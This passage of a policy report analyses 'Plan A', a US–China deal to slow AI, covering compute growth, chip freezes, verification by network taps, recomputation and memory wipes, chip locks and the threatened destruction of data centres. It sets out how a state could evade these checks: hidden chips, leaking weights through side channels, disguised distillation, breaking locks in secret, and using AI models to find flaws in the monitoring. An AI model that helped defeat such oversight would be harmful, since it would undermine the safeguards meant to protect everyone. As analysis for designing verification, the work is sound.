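| Growth in compute since 2030 | 100-fold | 10,000-fold |
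| Speed-up at 5 times per tenfold increase | 5² = 25 | 5⁴ = 625 |
| Duration | 2 weeks | 14 hours |
| Speed-up at 3 times per tenfold increase | 3² = 9 | 3⁴ = 81 |
| Duration | 6 weeks | 4 to 5 days |

A small change in one guess changes the estimate for 2040 almost eightfold. Even the longer durations leave other states very little time. Kokotajlo accepts the basic point that more compute would make the race faster and more frightening.

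The extreme figures are probably overstated. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* points out that compute isn't the only input to research. If an experiment takes a week, having more chips won't produce the result sooner, and compressing a year of research into a day would require avoiding nearly every such delay. There are also limits on how far extra chips can shorten a training run.

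The assumed growth is also open to doubt. If the stock grew by only 25% a year, the rate Europe 2031 expects by 2031, it would double in three years instead of growing 100-fold, and an explosion would be about 1.6 times faster. Plan A's much higher rate makes more sense in the economy it assumes, where AI and robots do most of the building.

Forethought is also concerned about how many parties could set off an explosion. In Plan A's figures, China has 8% of the world's compute before the deal and 20% by 2040, when the total is vastly larger. The plan also requires companies to publish new algorithms, including ones that the governments then ban. A defector could use all the banned algorithms at once, so progress that had no effect during the deal would suddenly take effect.

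### Why the plan lets compute grow

The AI Futures Project would rather see models improve through more compute than through new algorithms. Today's large models write out much of their reasoning in words that people can check. New algorithms might produce smaller models that reason in "neuralese", strings of internal numbers that nobody can read. Forethought agrees that this is a big advantage of using more compute.

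Chips are also easier to control than ideas. A reader commenting on Forethought's site argues that software progress is much less predictable, because somebody might find a method that learns from far less data, and that governments would struggle to agree on which research to allow. More legal compute also leaves hidden projects further behind. If a country hid 1.5% of the original stock and the legal stock grew 100-fold, the hidden chips would equal only 0.015% of the legal stock.

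*AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* lists reversibility among the plan's four principles, meaning that rival governments could destroy the data centres built after the deal if it collapsed. This would leave each country with roughly the chips it had at the start, and the inference fleet of that time would again set the limit on a quick breakout. The full stock would be available if the destruction failed.

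Forethought leans towards freezing the number of chips first and letting software improve slowly. Its best argument is that freezing hardware is the easier mistake to correct, because people can add chips later but will be very reluctant to destroy them after building 100 times as many. Forethought admits that new software would probably leak to secret projects, so it suggests stronger security and favouring algorithms that work only on very large systems.

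Effective capacity from conversion can still grow while hardware is frozen, though. If algorithms improved threefold a year, it would grow 100-fold in a little over four years, not much slower than in Plan A. A freeze works best with the slow software progress that Forethought has in mind, and it would need some way to keep that progress slow.

How much this matters depends on how dangerous the race would have been anyway. Forethought notes that if an intelligence explosion were 99% likely to kill everyone, making it 100 times faster could hardly make things worse. But if a shortage of compute would otherwise have prevented the explosion, building the chips creates the danger.

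### The case for a full shutdown

Some critics of Plan A would go further and destroy many of the existing chips, along with the chip factories and the machines that equip them. They argue that governments with enough resolve to carry out Plan A could also do this. If the agreement then collapsed, rebuilding might take 10 to 20 years, which would leave time to negotiate another one. The AI Futures Project includes a shutdown in its scenario as "Plan S" and regards it as a serious alternative.

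A pause that stopped training but let chip factories keep expanding would be poorly designed, because the stock of chips would grow for as long as the agreement lasted, and all of it could be used for training if the agreement collapsed. Letting chips age without replacing them would be better but slow. If 10% of the fleet were lost each year, 35% would remain after ten years, and with algorithms improving by 30% a year, those chips could still do almost five times as much training as the whole fleet could at the start. Governments that wanted a faster reduction would have to remove working chips, and users would lose some of the AI services that run on them.

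The AI Futures Project sees the main drawback of a shutdown as the likelihood that the agreement would eventually break down. Dismantling the chip supply would make a collapse less dangerous, but it would also make hidden chips more important. If governments cut the declared fleet to a tenth of its size, a hidden 1.5% of the original stock would equal about 15% of what remained, and a secret project with a decade to work might overtake everyone else. However, its chips would also age, and with the factories gone, it would have no way to buy new ones.

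## Measures that make an inference fleet harder to convert

An agreement can guard against the conversion of an inference fleet by monitoring it, or by changing the hardware to make conversion slower even without monitoring. Monitoring is the main defence against a secret breakout. Once a state has expelled the inspectors, only changes to its chips, networks or buildings will still slow the conversion.

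### Recording and recomputing the work

The simplest form of monitoring is a bandwidth limit on each rack, which barely affects text inference and reveals no secrets. But it hinders reinforcement learning much less than it hinders pretraining. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* concludes that the current prototypes would probably be ineffective.

A stronger check is to record the data crossing the link and later recompute some of it. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026), a MIRI working paper, describes how two governments that distrust each other could do this.

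1. A fibre splitter copies the signal on the link between a group of chips and the outside, and passes the copy to a device called a network tap.
2. The tap calculates a hash, or short fingerprint, of each batch of data and sends the inspector only the hashes. The inspector cannot read the data from a hash, but if the operator altered the data later, the hash would no longer match.
3. The operator keeps the data, or whatever it needs to reproduce them, with a log of what the chips were doing.
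4. The inspector later picks some hashes at random. The operator must load the matching data into a sealed group of computers inside the data centre.
5. Those computers check the data against the hashes, run the declared model on the recorded prompt and compare the result with the recorded answer.
6. They tell the inspector whether the work was what the operator declared, and very little else.

The recomputed answer has to match the original exactly. Chips round their results, and the rounding depends on the order of the additions, so the operator must also record the type of chip, the software versions, how it split the model across chips and how many requests the chips processed together. Only the last of these changes during normal service. Cankaya has reproduced a small model's arithmetic exactly in this way, but the software is still slow.

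Random sampling reduces the number of records an inspector has to check. If a share p of the records is false and the inspector checks n records chosen at random, the chance of finding at least one false record is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Records checked | Chance of detection if 1% are false | If 0.1% are false |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 10% |
| 300 | 95% | 26% |
| 1,000 | 99.996% | 63% |
| 3,000 | Almost 100% | 95% |

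The formula does not depend on the size of the fleet, so 300 checks work as well for a million chips as for a thousand. It assumes that a check always recognises a false record. Cankaya argues that sampling suits this problem because a state that wants to cheat in secret fails if the inspector catches it even once. But a faulty chip or a software bug might also cause a failed check. The two sides would have to agree beforehand on how to investigate failures, or a cheater could pass off every one as a malfunction.

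Recomputation also blocks some of the reinforcement learning that bandwidth limits would still allow. If the agreement allows only listed models, the operator cannot openly generate rollouts with updated weights, because recomputing them with a listed model would give different outputs. The operator could still have a listed model write examples for later distillation, since that looks like ordinary service. Software could screen the sampled text for this, but it is not known whether the screening would withstand a determined opponent.

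The taps capture only the traffic entering and leaving a group of chips, because traffic inside the group is too heavy to record cheaply. A group might contain a few hundred chips, which could do undeclared work and send nothing out, or leak the results through radio signals or power lines. Cankaya thinks filters, enclosures and jamming could hold such leaks below a few kilobits per second. At one kilobit per second, leaking a trillion-weight model at 8 bits per weight would take about 250 years.

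### What recomputation costs in money and secrecy

Cankaya wants the whole system to cost less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* reports Plan A's figure as 0.1 to 1% of the cost of each new data centre. Both numbers are closer to targets than measurements, because nobody has built the system at scale.

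Secrecy may be the bigger obstacle. The sealed computers would handle model weights, code and customers' conversations, and the inspector has to trust some of those computers. Cankaya proposes using at least three small clusters, one trusted by each side and one by a third party. All of them receive the same data, and nothing leaves unless they agree. The operator gets a copy of every outgoing message and forwards it through its own equipment to remove anything hidden in the timing or the light signal. A device could still leak one bit through a deliberate failure, so the two sides would need to cap the number of failures. Even a few leaked bits could matter here, whereas an inspector could tolerate much larger leaks from the operator's own chips.

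Users also lose some privacy, because the operator has to keep their conversations, or be able to reproduce them, for as long as the inspector may ask for them. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, an essay criticising Plan A, objects that taps on nearly all AI chips would let governments read most of what people do with AI. The plan would guarantee the deletion of users' data on only 100,000 H100-equivalents worldwide. One of the plan's creators replied that the plan would still work if it guaranteed deletion on a much larger share of chips, and that surveillance would probably be worse without a deal.

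Zero-knowledge proofs might eventually remove the need for sealed computers. They let an operator show that a particular model produced an answer without revealing the model's weights. The proofs are slow to generate. A system called zkLLM took 803 seconds on one A100 to prove one pass over 2,048 tokens by a model with 13 billion weights. But an inspector needs proofs for only a sample of answers, and a thousand such proofs would occupy one A100 for about nine days, a small load for a large operator. The remaining difficulties are that leading models are far bigger and that these proofs use whole-number arithmetic, so they don't reproduce a chip's rounding exactly.

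### Wiping the memory

An operator who secretly trains a model on a rack has to store the training progress somewhere. If inspectors regularly make the operator erase the rack's memory and reload an approved model, that progress is lost. But it is hard to prove that the operator erased everything.

1. The inspector sends the rack a random key, and the rack uses it to calculate enough numbers to fill all its memory.
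2. The inspector asks for the numbers at randomly chosen locations and allows about a millisecond for each answer. That is too short to recalculate a number or fetch it from elsewhere.
3. Correct answers show that the memory was full of these numbers and had no room for anything else.
4. The operator reloads the approved model.

Amodo Design, a hardware engineering firm, describes its tests of this method in *Memory Wipes*. From measurements on a server with H200s, the firm estimates that wiping the working memory of one GB200 tray (a rack holds several) would take 43 minutes. Disks are much slower to wipe. The firm's test drive was advertised at 4,000 MB per second but averaged about 160 over a full terabyte. At that rate, wiping a GB200 system with 15 TB of disk space would take more than 24 hours.

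These are extrapolations, because Amodo Design has not wiped a whole GB200 rack. All the rack's parts would have to be wiped at the same time, or the operator could move data from one part to another. The firm expects less than 1 GiB would be left unwiped, mostly memory that the operating system needs. The firm still has to deal with the graphics drivers and the memory inside network switches.

A daily wipe of 43 minutes would reduce service by about 3%, plus the time to reload the model, while one of 24 hours would leave no service. Operators could avoid the slow part, wiping the disks, by keeping them outside the racks, where inspectors could control what the racks load from them. Amodo Design is also looking at writing to many disks in parallel.

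Frequent wipes would make a bandwidth limit much more effective. A rack limited to 10 MB per second needs 28 hours to receive a modified trillion-weight model, so a rack wiped every day could never finish restoring one. Wipes would also stop a single rack from training by itself for weeks, which no limit on outside traffic can do. They would be less effective against training that changes only a small part of a model.

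### Accounting for the chips' capacity

Recomputation can show that the declared work is genuine, but not that it is all the work the chips did. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes adding up the declared work and comparing it with what the chips could have done. Power meters and other sensors supply an independent estimate of how busy the chips were. If a rack's log contains 20 hours of work for one day but its power use suggests it was busy for all 24, the operator has to explain the other four hours.

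Compute accounting could miss any diversion smaller than its margin of error. For OpenAI's estimated inference fleet of 3.5 million H100-equivalents, a 5% error could hide 175,000 of them. With bandwidth limited to 10 MB per second and 30% utilisation, those chips would need about three years to match the compute used to train Grok 4, but only about two days to reach 10^24 FLOP, the level at which MIRI's draft treaty bans training. Accounting would therefore have to be much more accurate to rule out a small secret run than a large one.

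Inference is also hard to account for, because a chip can be fully occupied while most of its arithmetic circuits are idle. An inspector would need a good model of how each kind of work uses arithmetic, memory and links. Baker and colleagues list this among the unsolved problems. Exact recomputation could help, because it shows how many requests the chips actually processed together.

### What exists so far

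No government or company runs a complete system of this kind. Amodo Design's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, from the second half of 2026, describes two projects under way. Amodo is building a pilot that taps and recomputes the work of a rack of H200s. Lucid Computing, a start-up, has fitted H100 servers with monitoring equipment and lets a government-funded team try to defeat it. That team controls the test plan and publishes both failures and successes, which should make its results more useful than results from a developer's own tests.

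Opinions differ on how close this is to being usable in a treaty. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) says inspectors can verify, now or soon, how much computing power a party has and how it divides that power between training and inference. Cankaya thinks such totals reveal too little to catch a careful cheater. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) expects that within a few years governments could verify what data centres do, if they made a serious effort that included building a data centre both sides had checked. Baker and colleagues think a party could probably get around the technical methods until researchers make substantial progress.

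Other methods need little preparation. Governments could protect whistleblowers, interview staff and use their intelligence agencies as they do now. These methods are less predictable, since they depend on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. But these methods may be the only ones that would reveal preparations made away from the chips, such as writing training software or buying network switches.

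### Obstacles that remain after inspectors leave

A state that expels the inspectors can remove their taps and limits the same day. The table gives rough estimates of how much longer other measures would delay conversion.

| Measure | Delay after the inspectors leave | What would undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Removing the backend network | Little for modern racks; up to six months for older servers | Spare switches and cables |
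| Replacing the frontend with slow equipment as well | One to six months | Spare switches and cables |
| Using chips that cannot train | A year or more, if new chips are hard to get | A hidden or leftover stock of GPUs |
| Cutting the fleet to a tenth | The main run takes up to ten times as long | New chips or better algorithms |
| Requiring permission signals | Indefinite if the lock holds | Disabling the lock in advance |
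| Putting data centres within a rival's reach | Indefinite for any site the rival destroys | Delay, defence or a failure of will |

Removing only the backend network is a weak measure, because modern racks can train nearly as fast over an ordinary frontend network. Fitting both networks with slow equipment would help more, but not for long against a state that had stockpiled faster parts. Network switches are easier to stockpile than AI chips because every data centre uses them.

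Chips that cannot train would give longer protection, but replacing a fleet takes years. The protection also requires that no training cluster can use the rollouts those chips generate.

Better algorithms would offset a tenfold cut in the fleet in about nine years if they improved by 30% a year, or in about two years if they improved threefold each year.

### Chips that need permission to run

With permission signals, chips stop working unless they regularly receive a new message from outside. The chip, or a device attached to it, holds a key for checking the message. Each valid message lets the chip run for a fixed time or a fixed number of operations. Under Plan A, the United States and China would each send the encrypted "continue" messages that the other's chips need. A government that detected a violation would stop sending them.

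The longer each permit lasts, the more training a converted site could do before it expires. A site with 1.4 million H100-equivalents and a full backend network could do about 2 × 10^26 FLOP in a week, nearly half the compute used to train Grok 4. Even in an hour, it could pass 10^24 FLOP. Shorter permits would limit this training, but any fault in the messaging system would interrupt the service sooner.

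Today's chips have no built-in controls that could withstand tampering by a government. According to the treaty notes published with Yudkowsky and Soares's book If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, developing secure on-chip controls would take two to five years, based on a 2024 estimate. The notes suggest that factories or owners could then add the controls to existing chips in another one or two years, provided that governments had kept track of the chips. Until the controls are installed, according to the notes, the only options are to gather the chips at declared sites or destroy them.

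Nobody knows how long a lock would hold. The owner has the chips in its own buildings and could practise breaking the lock on a few of them in secret for years. If it succeeded, the lock would not delay conversion, and the rival would find this out only when it stopped sending permission signals and the chips kept running. Permission signals also let the rival switch off a country's AI services over an unrelated dispute.

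### Plan A's threat to destroy data centres

Plan A backs up the locks with a physical threat, which it calls mutually assured compute destruction. The United States would build its new data centres in Mongolia, close to China, and China would build its new ones in Canada, close to the United States. If either country broke the deal, the other could destroy the violator's data centres, but would expect to lose its own in return.

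*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by one of the plan's co-authors, explains the choice of sites. If the sites were far from the rival, their owner might try to hold them by force, or the rival might decide it would lose too much by attacking them. The United States could not defend Mongolia against China, so it would destroy its own equipment as it left to keep China from seizing it, and no one would have to bomb the site.

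The threat covers only data centres built after the deal. Each country would also keep a protected stock of chips, which the plan calls cold storage. Forethought describes these stocks as matching what each country had before the deal, with 80% of the total in the United States and 8% in China. If that is right, each country could still convert its original fleet to training after the deal collapsed. *Five counterintuitive insights* says the countries could agree on smaller stocks. It also suggests adding large numbers of chips with a fixed, relatively safe model built into their circuits, which would preserve some service without adding training capacity.

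Forethought doubts that the threat would work, for three reasons. One is that a violation might not be detected in time. By the 2030s, a violator with a vastly larger stock of chips might need only days to create superintelligence, and it could copy out its weights and discoveries just before losing its data centres. It could also use millions of capable AI models to find flaws in the monitoring. Forethought proposes that all AI models refuse such work. For the present fleet, detection within days would probably be fast enough, since even a well-prepared breakout would take about seven weeks.

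The threat also depends on being able to destroy the sites quickly. A violator could disable the locks beforehand, disrupt the other side's forces and fly in troops to guard its buildings. Forethought suggests banning each country from keeping any military presence near its own data centres. Adding a third power such as Europe complicates the arrangement, because some of Europe's sites would presumably be near China and the United States would have to rely on China to destroy them.

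Forethought's greatest worry is that a government might not punish a violation. In nuclear deterrence, fear of retaliation keeps both sides from attacking, but here it would discourage a government from punishing the violator, because the government would lose its own data centres too. To keep the violator from soon rebuilding, it would also have to destroy the violator's chip factories and robots, which by then might make up most of the physical economy.

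China would have a further reason to hesitate before punishing an American violation, because it would lose most of its relative position. In Plan A's figures for 2040, the United States has 35% of the world's computing power and China 20%, a ratio of less than two to one. If both were reduced to their protected stocks, the ratio would be ten to one in the United States' favor.

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* adds that an AI violation would give no signal as clear as a missile on a radar screen, so governments would have to rely on experts, who often disagree. The plan has no procedure for settling disputes short of destruction, and a country that depended less on AI chips than its rival might trigger the destruction to gain an advantage. One of the plan's creators replied that transparency and mutual vulnerability would still be better than the present situation, and that they would gladly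 adopt a better procedure if somebody proposed one.

Having owners destroy their own sites is a good way to reduce the risk that enforcement would start a war. It does much less to overcome reluctance to enforce, because somebody still has to decide that a violation is serious enough to start the process. Forethought suggests letting highly reliable AI systems bomb the data centres without human approval. That would remove the hesitation, but a false alarm could then destroy much of the world economy, and governments would be arming the kind of technology they had agreed to restrain.

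### Winding the service down

Governments could also reduce the danger by removing the fleet itself on a published schedule. The next table shows how long the US and Chinese inference fleets would take to match the compute used to train Grok 4, assuming today's algorithms, 30% utilisation and an ordinary frontend network. The fleets are estimated at 14 million and 2 million H100-equivalents respectively.

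| Share of the fleet left | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| All | 2 days | 12 days |
| Half | 3 days | 24 days |
| A tenth | 17 days | 4 months |
| 2% | 3 months | 20 months |
| 1% | 6 months | 3.3 years |

Most of a wind-down's benefit against an open breakout comes at the end, when little of the fleet is left. Removing half of the American fleet would add less than two days of warning, while going from 2% of the fleet to 1% would add almost three months. A wind-down that stopped halfway would greatly disrupt service for users and add very little warning, although it would reduce what a party could divert in secret.

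The early cuts might be painless if models kept needing less compute to run and demand stayed flat. With deeper cuts or growing demand, people would lose tools they had come to rely on, and safety researchers would lose models to study. The loss would be large. Kokotajlo expects that AI frozen at today's level would still change the world over 20 years as much as the internet did, according to *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*. Countries would also have less reason to join an agreement that didn't promise them lasting AI service.

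However, if the service runs indefinitely, the fleet will still be there if the agreement fails. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* cites an estimate that an international slowdown has about a 50% chance of breaking down or seriously degrading within ten years, which is about 7% a year if the risk is spread evenly. If governments removed the fleet over five years, there would be about a 29% chance of this happening before the fleet was gone, with most of the risk coming while it was still large. With a permanent fleet, the chance would be the full 50% over ten years and would keep rising after that.

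A wind-down schedule would give a state that was thinking of breaking the agreement a reason to act before it lost its chips. Rivals would have to remove chips at the same pace, and inspectors would have to see them destroyed, since an owner could switch idle chips back on. A wind-down would also do little to stop developers refining existing models, which needs far fewer chips, unless governments removed the most capable models' weights too.

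Replacing GPUs with fixed-model chips before scrapping the GPUs would spare users much of the loss. But factories would have to make the new chips during the pause, and operators could hardly update the models if somebody found a serious flaw in them. A cheaper compromise is to set a date for the wind-down when the agreement starts, and to postpone it only if the monitoring has passed tests by a hostile team. Companies that wanted to keep their chips would then have a strong reason to get the monitoring working.
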